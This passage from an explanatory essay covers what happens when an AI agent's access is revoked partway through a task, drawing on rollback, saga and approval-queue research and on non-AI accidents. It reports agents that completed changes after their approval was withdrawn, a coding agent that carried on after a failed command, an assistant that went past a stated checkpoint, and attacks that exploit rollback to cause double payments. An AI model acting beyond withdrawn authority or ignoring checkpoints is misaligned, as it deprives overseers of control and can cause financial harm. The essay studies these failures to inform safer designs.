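Khan found 13 public reports of such failures in the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated work after a resume, five concern parallel approval requests and two concern cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. Khan treats the count as a minimum, not a rate, and most of the reports come from the project with the largest tracker. None of the five reports on parallel approvals describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding. An operator may never notice when this happens, or may blame the tool.

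There seems to be no well-documented public case in which revoking an agent's access left a particular task half finished. The nearest is Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company acted on a directive from the Trump administration to prevent foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic's statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, says that the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and that the company had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers.

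Noqta (2026), a weaker source, reported that active sessions were ending with errors and that new sessions defaulted to other models. If so, some agents probably stopped between two steps of a job, but none of these accounts describes such a case. The withdrawal took away the model that chose an agent's next action, but unlike revoking a credential, it would have left the agent's keys to the customer's own databases and accounts valid. A replacement model could therefore in principle have finished the work.

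A better-documented loss shows the damage an incomplete sequence can do. In July 2025 a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move files into a new folder. By the user's account, the command to create the folder failed and the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. The computer then treated the missing folder's name as a new file name, so each file the agent moved overwrote the one before. The agent kept all its permissions throughout, but revocation can create the same danger if it blocks one step and leaves the agent able to perform the next.

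### Checking authority at the commit point

Many systems check an approval early and act on it later. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code; the flaws have all since been fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For instance, one OpenClaw flaw let a queued action run after the owner had tightened the policy against it.

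Under the proposed rule, a service must confirm authority in the same indivisible operation that makes the effect permanent. It needs a complete justification for that exact action: a live grant, facts that are still current, finished prerequisites, a match between the approved and actual requests, and a route that nobody has cancelled. These parts must all belong to the same justification. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8. The approval for version 7 is still live, but the owner of the approval for version 8 has revoked it. A service that checks separately for a live approval and the current version will find both, and will allow a change to version 8 that no live approval covers.

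Santos-Grueiro tested what agents do when authority changes during a task. The study gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The owner then withdrew the approval or altered a condition, in 36 runs per model for each kind of signal. With no signal, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 runs without authority and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a notice, those numbers fell to 1 and 0. The agent could not have discovered many of the silent changes, so those runs don't show disobedience. But the agent's own tools could have revealed 14 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 of these and Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

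Giving agents a tool to look up the current status had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the status changed in 34 of 36 runs and made only 2 unauthorised changes, but Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 runs and made 22 unauthorised changes. Services that check authority at the commit point stop unauthorised work more dependably than a warning to the agent does. They accepted no unauthorised changes, regardless of what the agent had noticed.

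Agents also leave work unfinished. In 42 runs per model on the protected services, the agent could have completed the task legitimately after the change, for example by refreshing an outdated fact. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in 16. Agents did better when their instructions named an alternative. In a set of coding tasks, three models lost permission to publish to a live system without being told, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a test system for which they had separate permission. The transfer agent has no such alternative for its credit. The bank can correctly accept the debit while the agent has permission, then correctly refuse the credit after that permission is revoked, leaving the money stranded. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee explicitly does not cover completion or recovery.

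The check is harder when one organisation holds the approval and another holds the account, because neither can see the other's records at the instant of payment. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation. The approval service issues a single-use pass for one exact action, with an expiry time, and the account service uses up the pass as it makes the change. If the pass lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the action can happen at most τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issued the pass. With a 30-second pass and clocks accurate to one second, that limit is 32 seconds.

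A reservation stays valid after revocation until it expires, which is a weakness if the company needs an immediate stop but can be an advantage for the transfer. If the approval service issues the pass for the credit just before the debit, a revocation a few seconds later no longer leaves the money debited but not credited, and a thief who controls the agent can use the pass only to pay B the 10,000 euros it was due. However, the company cannot stop that one payment for about half a minute, which matters if B turns out to be fraudulent.

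## Undoing work after access has ended

If a revocation leaves 10,000 euros debited from account A but not credited to B, the company can either finish the transfer or put the money back. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey commissioned by the vendor Kore.ai in which 79 per cent of respondents had reversed an agent's action. But undoing a step requires access and can itself cause harm, even when it looks like the cautious choice.

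### Rollback, compensating actions and effects beyond both

Rollback, the return to a recorded earlier state, leaves no trace of the later steps, but it works only for systems whose state the company can record and restore. *Cordon* (2026), a design that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, offers true rollback only for recoverable local state. It holds effects on outside services back until a final check, and commits a transaction T only if

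valid(T) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D),

meaning that T still fits the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy, that the outside effects E are still waiting, and that the local state W and D can be restored. If the company revokes the agent's authority before this point, the transaction aborts cleanly. Holding effects back is less useful when the agent needs a real answer from one service before it can call the next, as it does when the credit has to wait for a confirmed debit.

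A compensating action offsets a step without erasing it. Refunding 10,000 euros restores the account's balance, but the statement shows both entries, and a bill that went unpaid in the meantime is still late.

Neither method can undo sending an email or disclosing a record. The company can restore its own mail server from a backup, but the recipient keeps the message, and a correction only adds a second message. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore sorts actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. An action's label can change over time, though. A credit to B is easy to offset while the money is still in the account, but much harder once B has spent it.

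### The saga method

Databases can make a long job all-or-nothing by locking the records it uses until it ends, which delays shorter jobs that need the same records. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting the long job into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. Only the individual transactions are all-or-nothing. For the saga as a whole, the system guarantees that either every transaction completes or compensating transactions amend the ones that did.

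Write Tᵢ for a step and Cᵢ for the action that offsets it. If a saga fails after step j, the usual order of events is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

For the transfer, the pairs are:

| Step | Compensating action | Permission the compensation needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T₁: debit A by 10,000 euros | C₁: credit A with 10,000 euros | Credit A |
| T₂: credit B with 10,000 euros | C₂: debit B by 10,000 euros | Debit B |
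| T₃: log the transfer | C₃: log its reversal | Write to the log |

If B's bank rejects the credit because the account has closed, only T₁ has taken effect, so the system runs C₁. Until C₁ finishes, anyone who looks at A sees a balance that is 10,000 euros lower and may act on it.

The undoing can also stop halfway if a company revokes access while it is under way. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* advises systems to record how to reverse each step. It describes the reversal, called a compensating transaction, as "itself an eventually consistent operation", which means that it passes through intermediate states before it settles, and an interruption can leave the system in one of them.

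Sagas suit programs whose steps a developer knows in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. SagaLLM adapts sagas for agents and generates the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM prompts a language model to find the compensating operation and fill in its inputs, and that the model can get either wrong. A refund sent to the wrong account, for example, would add a second loss to the first. RAC works from a log of the agent's actions, which at least ties the refund to a recorded debit.

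### An undo step needs authority

In classical planning research, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions π restores the initial state. *POLAR* (2026) uses this definition in its work on agents' tool calls. The definition does not require that anyone be allowed to carry out π. Under Zhou and Zhang's condition A(π) ⊆ G, an agent can reverse a step only if the permissions it holds, G, include all the permissions A(π) that some such π requires. Revocation shrinks G and can therefore make a step irreversible for the agent even when the accounts themselves have not changed. The agent would make the refund C₁ with the credential that the company has just revoked, so the bank refuses the refund for the same reason that it refused the credit.

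Least privilege can create this problem before anyone revokes anything. The narrowest grant for the transfer covers only its three forward steps, so it doesn't permit the credit to A that would undo it. This omission won't show up when the transfer succeeds.

Two designs from 2026 take opposite approaches to authorising an undo. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that controls what agents may do, any compensation would be a separately authorised operation. Under Tallam's rule, a policy that allows an action under some condition implicitly allows its compensation if the condition later fails. The refund could therefore go ahead after the approval for the transfer had lapsed. However, the rule adds a second permission to every such policy, and the second can be more dangerous than the first. Reversing a credit to B, for example, requires permission to take money out of B's account. The implicit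 permission seems reasonable for C₁, which returns money to where it came from, but C₂ should be authorised separately.

### Permissions that only undo

A company could instead grant an undo-only permission before work starts and keep it in force when revoking the rest. For the transfer, this permission would allow one credit to A of at most 10,000 euros, and only for a day. It would apply only if the bank has a record of the matching debit and the credit to B has not gone through.

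This makes it much easier to justify a cut. Suppose that a sound agent completes the refund 95 per cent of the time and that the delay costs the company 100 euros. Cutting off a sound agent after the debit then costs 0.05 × 10,000 + 100 = 600 euros on average. A compromised agent would not bother with the refund, so cutting it off still costs 10,000, compared with 50,000 if it keeps its access. With p as the probability of compromise, the cut is better when

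50,000p > 600(1 − p) + 10,000p, or p > 0.015.

Without the refund, cutting off the agent's access was justified only if the probability of compromise was above 20 per cent, so an alarm that put it at 8 per cent was too weak to justify stranding the money. The same alarm easily justifies cutting off access when an uncompromised agent can still clean up afterwards.

The calculation assumes that a compromised agent can't misuse the refund. If B's bank has made the payment but its reply was lost, a refund leaves the money in both accounts, and a thief who controls both the agent and B has a reason to cause this. So the bank holding A must confirm what happened at B's bank before it allows the refund, and the company may be unable to get that confirmation quickly. In other settings, an attacker can benefit from the undo itself. For example, an agent that is allowed to reverse software updates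 can bring back a security flaw that an update had fixed.

Another option is to give the undo permission to a different program. *POLAR* describes STRATUS, which has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions and can revert them across the system. The company can then revoke all of the working agent's access. But the undo agent needs enough authority to reverse any working agent's actions, which makes it a more valuable target than most of those agents. A false entry in its stack could also lead it to reverse an action that never happened.

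### Recovery accounts and the Facebook outage

A person with a separate recovery account can make the refund even if the agent is hostile. This is slower, because that person first has to work out which steps took effect. The account also needs broad permissions, because nobody knows in advance which kind of failure will occur. Most of the time those permissions sit unused, which is contrary to the principle of least privilege. Locking the account away reduces the risk of theft but makes it slower to use in an emergency.

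Any method of undoing work also has to function when other things have failed. Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 shows how this can go wrong, although it involved no AI agent. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that, during routine maintenance, engineers had issued a command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command took down every backbone connection. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug kept it from working.

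An automatic precaution then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into addresses, stop advertising their own location to the internet when they cannot reach the data centres, because that normally indicates a fault in their network connection. With the whole backbone down, all of them did this at once, so nobody could find them even though they were still running.

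The engineers could not reach the data centres by the normal route, and the out-of-band network kept for such emergencies was also down. The loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook sent people to the buildings, but physical security slowed them down, and the routers were hard to modify even in person. Once the network was back, the engineers restored services gradually, because a sudden increase of tens of megawatts in power use could have damaged electrical systems. They had practised restoring services in drills, but never with the whole backbone down.

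Facebook's engineers still had permission to repair the network throughout the outage, but they couldn't use it. A company that disables a shared login service to stop an agent could likewise lock out the person who holds the recovery account. Practising the recovery with that service switched off would show whether this happens. Facebook still thought its hardening was worthwhile because it made everyday security much better, even though it slowed recovery from a rare event. The same tradeoff looks sensible for a stranded transfer that can wait an hour.

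### Snapshots the agent cannot touch

Snapshots let a company undo an agent's changes to data the company stores itself, even after the agent has lost access. In *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), the agent can only propose actions, and a separate process carries them out. Before that process overwrites or deletes a file or writes to a database, it saves the state of whatever the action will affect. The agent has no access to the process, so a compromised agent can't destroy the snapshots, and restoring them doesn't require the agent's credentials. Fokou acknowledges that snapshots can't undo sent emails or calls to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

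A snapshot is also another copy of the data, which the company has to protect and eventually delete. Restoring a snapshot can destroy good work. If the company returns A's ledger to its state before the debit, it also loses every later payment that other people made from A. Tallam similarly notes that when several agents work on the same data, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

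A restored snapshot may also bring back permissions that the company has withdrawn. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, count permissions and credentials among the things that an agent with lasting memory carries from one task to the next. If a snapshot includes them, restoring it could undo the revocation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) mentions "restore intersection" among the controls in Agent libOS. The natural form of such a rule is

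G(restored) = G(snapshot) ∩ G(now),

so the agent gets back only permissions that it held then and would still hold today. This keeps the revocation in force, and it also keeps the refund out of reach unless somebody has deliberately left that permission in place.

Few published systems include a way to undo an agent's work. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and call rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of an agent's stored state. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found recovery clearly visible in 2 of them and control of tool use in 40. They studied only public material, so companies may have recovery mechanisms that they don't describe publicly.

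### When a correct rollback breaks security

Wu and colleagues asked whether an agent can safely continue after a rollback that worked exactly as its developers intended. They reviewed 12 systems that save checkpoints, which are snapshots an agent can resume from, and tested five. LangGraph and CrewAI save the state of the agent framework, such as the conversation and task progress. Hermes and Cline save the project files. E2B saves the files and memory of the whole isolated computer the agent runs in.

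The researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each system, 1,735 runs in all, with DeepSeek-v4 as the model. In each run they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own mechanism. They found five kinds of failure, and one run could show several:

| Failure | What happens after the rollback | Runs affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete internal state | The checkpoint omitted something the agent relies on, such as its files. | 1,166 (67.2%) |
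| Inconsistent checkpoint | The restored parts come from different moments, such as a passed test and the file as it was before the fix. | 489 (28.2%) |
| External state mismatch | Something outside has changed, so an old decision no longer fits. | 198 (11.4%) |
| Unbound replay | The agent takes a different path the second time, and an approval for the first path may still count. | 1,174 (67.7%) |
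| Unrecorded external effect | An action has taken effect outside, but the agent's record of it is gone. | 40 (2.3%) |

These figures measure hazards, not attacks. Wu and colleagues used a broad test, counting state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. But they also picked 30 of the failures and built an attack on each, assuming the agent had installed a malicious set of instructions, and all 30 attacks succeeded.

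The low figure for unrecorded effects is weak evidence about agents that handle money. Most of the benchmark tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, so few had outside effects that could go unrecorded. E2B, which saves the most, showed neither of the first two failures but still showed the other three, because snapshots of the agent's computer don't include the bank's records.

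One of the attacks produced a double payment in LangGraph. A user approved an invoice, and the system saved a checkpoint. The next step submitted the payment and then tried to fetch a receipt from a service that the attacker controlled. That service returned an error, so the step never finished and LangGraph saved no record of the payment. On recovery, the agent went back to the checkpoint, where the approval was valid and the invoice looked unpaid, and paid again. The payment request had no stable identifier that would have marked the second request as a repeat of the first. If revoking the agent's access blocked the receipt, the payment would also go unrecorded, and the agent could pay again as soon as someone restored its access.

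If an agent is interrupted between taking an action and saving a record of it, the outside service has to help it recover reliably, for example by recognising repeated requests or keeping its own lasting record of what it has done. Changing the order of the two steps doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to resources, and interrupted each one between the two steps. When the agent acted first, recovery failed in 90 workflows, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved first, recovery failed in 93, because the agent could skip an action that had never happened.

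### Removing new code at Knight Capital

In August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital made an emergency worse by going back to an earlier version of its software. This case involved no AI agent either. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it had moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started and kept sending orders to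 the market regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. New customer orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over 460 million dollars. The SEC order doesn't include an estimate of how much of the loss came from removing the code.

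In Wu and colleagues' terms, this was an external state mismatch. The rollback restored the old software correctly, but the meaning of the flag on incoming orders had changed. An agent restored to last week's version could likewise misread messages that other programs now write in a new format. Before restoring anything, a team needs to check that the old version will work with the rest of the system as it is now.

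Knight is also a strong case for cutting access quickly. Its servers could trade throughout, and disconnecting them would have stopped new orders from adding to the losses. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. But disconnecting would not have undone the trades Knight had already made. By the end, it held about 3.5 billion dollars of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about 3.15 billion dollars of shares it did not own in 74 others. Knight could offset those trades only by making more, so it needed to cut off the faulty servers while keeping another route to the market open for its staff.

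## Removing a power that prevents harm

At Knight, the power to trade caused the damage and was also needed to repair it. A protective permission is one whose use reduces harm, such as the right to brake, raise an alarm, take a backup or write to a log. The transfer agent also has one, the right to write to the log. If the company revokes the agent's credential after the debit, the agent can't record the transfer, and the clerk who has to correct the accounts has less information.

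The same permission can prevent harm in one situation and cause it in another, so an administrator who withdraws it loses its good uses along with its bad ones. Hard braking can save a pedestrian on a city street but cause a pile-up on a motorway. An agent allowed to raise alarms can raise so many that reviewers stop reading them. Pulling over after a collision is normally a sensible precaution, but in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi that did so dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

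Whether harm then rises depends on premise 4, that someone at least as able as the agent takes over. For a protective permission, this depends on who holds the power after the withdrawal, whether that person knows they hold it, and whether they have time to act.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

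The car, a Volvo XC90, came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had added its own driving system, an agent that steered, accelerated and braked along mapped routes while an employee in the driver's seat watched the road. Volvo's warning and emergency braking were off whenever Uber's system was on. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

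Uber also restricted its own system's braking. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking, the system delayed braking for one second. Uber called this delay action suppression and intended it to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist. During that second, the system could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her. If braking within its limits could still avoid the collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact.

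| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each change discards her earlier positions, so the system never predicts that she will enter the car's lane. |
| 1.5 | 44 | The system places her partly in the lane and plans to steer around her. |
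| 1.2 | 43 | Steering around her is no longer possible. Action suppression begins, with no alert. |
| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | 41 | Suppression ends, the alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system. |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

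Uber had left emergency braking to the operator, but an operator who was not already watching the road had almost no chance of braking in time. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert at the start of the suppression would have left only 1.2 seconds, and the car needed 2.1 seconds of maximum braking to stop from 44 mph.

Volvo later simulated what its disabled system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before. Braking alone avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was simulating its own product, however, and assumed ideal sensors. The system's stated speed range for pedestrians also ended at 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the brakes would have engaged.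 But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber had removed another safeguard about five months earlier, when it cut the crew from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to take notes on the car's behaviour, and single crews let the company run more cars. But the second person could also spot hazards and remind the driver of her duties. Supervisors could have checked the in-car video for inattention but rarely did. The NTSB observes that the effect of removing one layer of protection depends on which others remain. Uber relied on the same operator to make up for all three removals, while still permitting the car to drive at up to 45 mph.

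Uber suspended testing the next day and resumed it that December. By then it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority, so Volvo's protections could stay on. It had also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about driving at 45. The two systems did conflict, but engineers could fix that without disabling either one's emergency braking.

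### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had more time than the Tempe operator and still could not use the control they were given. Their Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot was not an AI agent, but it handed over control as many agent designs propose, by stopping when its data became unreliable. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes what followed.

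At 2:10:05, the airspeed readings disagreed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. According to the BEA, the designers probably made the systems disconnect to avoid wrong commands based on inconsistent airspeeds. That is a good reason, since an autopilot working from false speeds could endanger the aircraft.

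The captain was resting. One of the two copilots immediately said that he had the controls, so there was no doubt about who was flying. He then raised the nose too far, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but neither copilot mentioned it. When the captain returned after about a minute and a half, the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

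The copilots knew that the autopilot was off but not why. Their displays showed no message that the airspeeds disagreed. They noticed the loss of speed readings within about ten seconds but never called for the procedure that covers it, and neither had trained in manual flying at high altitude. The stall warning then misled them. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers no longer accepted the angle readings, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. At least twice he responded by raising the nose again.

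The withdrawal was also only partial, because the automation could no longer steer but could still give advice. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to point the aircraft, stayed engaged. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times, sometimes indicating a climb, and the BEA thinks they may have influenced the pilot. A company makes a similar partial withdrawal if it revokes an agent's right to change records because the agent's data are unreliable, but still shows the agent's recommendations to the clerk who takes over.

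Other crews had stayed close to their flight paths during similar failures. They too had not applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard the stall warning had thought it irrelevant. Their success helped persuade the manufacturer, the airline and the authorities that the risk was under control. The BEA concluded that the safety model wrongly assumed a crew could always control the flight path at first and then diagnose the fault quickly.

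### People who only monitor

The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the BEA's director as saying the accident resulted above all from the crew "losing situation awareness". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines situation awareness as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of one's surroundings, and argues that people lose it when they move from doing a task to watching a machine do it. People also get worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, according to research the NTSB cites. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times. So premise 4 can become less true as an agent improves, because its reliability leaves the person backing it up less prepared.

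Developers who supervise coding agents describe something similar. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a proposed design for overseeing such agents, 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, who had difficulty reviewing agent-written code and sometimes took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Both studies rely on self-reports from small groups, so they are better evidence of how developers work and what worries them than of how much skill they lose.

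A person may also get no chance to step in. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), a report on one software project, describes how a coding assistant can complete and save a chain of unwanted changes before a person is due to check them, even though no single step looks like a violation. The project had stated its checkpoint only as a preference, and the assistant went past it, so the developers replaced it with a gate where the assistant had to stop.

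### How long a handover takes

Driving research has the best measurements of how long people take to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and defines takeover time as the interval between a request to take control and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Data from four manufacturers gave shorter averages, from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, so a system that allows only the average time will give many of them too little time to take over.

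The first touch of the brake is also not the end of the manoeuvre. The same researchers ran a simulator experiment, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), on the extra time drivers need after they have resumed control. Their review proposes allowing

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

Drivers may ignore a very early takeover request because they think it is a false alarm, so more warning is not always better. The Tempe operator got 0.2 seconds of warning, compared with at least four seconds in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), an experiment with 37 participants.

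There seem to be no comparable timings for people who take over from software agents, and the nearest evidence comes from agents that take over from other agents. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and gave the unfinished work to a successor. Some successors received only the files, and others also received a record of what the first agent had done. The record cut the median number of steps by 20 to 59 per cent, depending on the successor model and the kind of record. Takeovers took the most work when the first agent had already failed a test and begun to change its approach, because the files did not show what it had tried.

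A record did much less to help successors finish the job. The work was still incomplete at 110 of the interruption points. Successors with only the files completed 13.6 to 23.6 per cent of these jobs, and the best kind of record raised the range to between 23.6 and 28.2 per cent. The models were fairly small, and stronger ones would probably do better, but a company can't assume that a replacement will finish the work just because it has the necessary access.

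The full event log saved the most steps, and an agent's harness can keep that log without the agent's help. A company can therefore preserve this protection while it revokes everything else.

### When to remove a protective power anyway

Uber's worry about false braking deserves a serious answer, because a protective power that misfires can do more harm than it prevents. Suppose that over some distance a car meets r real emergencies and f false ones. Let H be the harm that hard braking prevents in a real emergency, M the harm it causes in a false one, and b the share of real emergencies that a person would handle equally well. Removing the power then lowers total harm only if

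fM > r(1 − b)H.

In an invented example, an agent faces one real emergency, in which failing to brake hard does 100 units of harm, and 50 false ones, in which braking hard does one unit each. Removing hard braking prevents 50 units of harm but adds 100(1 − b), where b is the share of real emergencies the person catches, so removal is right only if the person catches more than half. With an attentive operator who catches 90 per cent, removal adds 10 units and is justified. With a distracted operator who catches 20 per cent, it adds 80 and is a mistake. The false alarm rate alone is therefore not enough to judge such a removal. If the agent is compromised, an attacker can choose the moment when braking does most damage. The harm from wrongful braking, M, may then be so large that the company should remove the power even if the backup is poor.

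The estimate of b has to come from the people who will take over, in realistic conditions. They need to know that the power is now theirs and what else has changed, and even the slower ones need enough time to finish the manoeuvre. Uber could have learned much of this from videos it already had.

If no such person is available, the company should also stop the dangerous activity that the power protects against. Ma, Li and colleagues' agents sometimes carried on after their backups had failed, so an administrator who revokes an agent's right to take backups should also revoke its right to delete. Before the crash, Uber limited the car's braking without also lowering its top speed.

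An airliner must keep flying while its crew works out what is wrong. Disconnecting Air France 447's autopilot may well have been right, since its airspeed data were unreliable, but safety then depended entirely on the handover to the crew. The BEA therefore recommended regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude. It also asked regulators to consider requiring a cockpit display of the wing's angle to the air, which would have shown the crew directly that they were stalling.

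## Approval requests that exceed what reviewers can handle

Changing a permission from "allowed" to "ask first" leaves the agent able to do everything it could do before, but a person now has to read each request and decide. If the transfer agent's payments need approval, a clerk in the finance department has to review them. Premise 4, that someone at least as able takes over, then depends on how many other requests that clerk has to handle. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the malfunctions that worry AI safety researchers.

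### One reviewer and ten agents

Suppose ten agents together take 1,000 actions an hour, and one reviewer clears 20 requests an hour, or one every three minutes. If 1.6 per cent of the actions need approval, 16 requests arrive each hour. The reviewer has time to spare, yet requests still queue, because several sometimes arrive close together and some take longer than three minutes to judge. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, requests arrive independently at random, at an average of λ an hour, and review times vary randomly around an average that lets the reviewer clear μ an hour. The mean time from request to decision is then

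1 / (μ − λ) hours.

With μ = 20 and λ = 16, this is a quarter of an hour: 12 minutes of waiting and three of review. About one request in seven takes more than half an hour. The mean rises steeply as the reviewer's spare time runs out:

| Share of actions needing approval | Requests an hour | Mean time to a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | 8 | 5 minutes |
| 1.6% | 16 | 15 minutes |
| 1.8% | 18 | 30 minutes |
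| 1.9% | 19 | 1 hour |
| 2.5% | 25 | No stable mean; the backlog grows by 5 an hour |

When 2.5 per cent of actions need approval, about 40 requests are waiting after an eight-hour shift, and a new one waits two hours for its turn. An administrator who raises that share from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent adds only nine requests an hour, out of 1,000 actions.

The backlog can grow without limit only if agents carry on with other work while they wait. If each agent stops until it has an answer, at most ten requests can be open at once. But the team is then limited to 800 actions an hour, because the reviewer can make only 20 decisions an hour. Any stopped agent may also have left something half finished, as the transfer agent does if it has to wait for approval after the debit.

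### Requests with a shared cause

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. This assumption fails when agents share a login service, a supplier or a stretch of road. Suppose the shared login service breaks down and each of the ten agents raises six extra requests within a few minutes. Those 60 requests alone would take the reviewer three hours. But 16 ordinary requests an hour keep arriving, so the backlog shrinks by only four an hour and takes 15 hours to clear. Averaged over a 40-hour week, the load rises from 16 to 17.5 requests an hour, which is still below the reviewer's capacity, so a weekly report of average load would show nothing wrong.

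Engineers at refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. They call it an alarm flood when more than about ten alarms reach one operator within ten minutes. In July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed several units at once at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and some five hours later an explosion there injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. It criticised the number of alarms and how poorly the plant prioritised them. An operator has to diagnose the cause of an alarm, which is harder than approving or rejecting an AI agent's request. A refinery also keeps running while its alarms pile up, whereas an approval gate holds the action back until someone answers, which is safer only if waiting does no harm.

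### The San Francisco blackout

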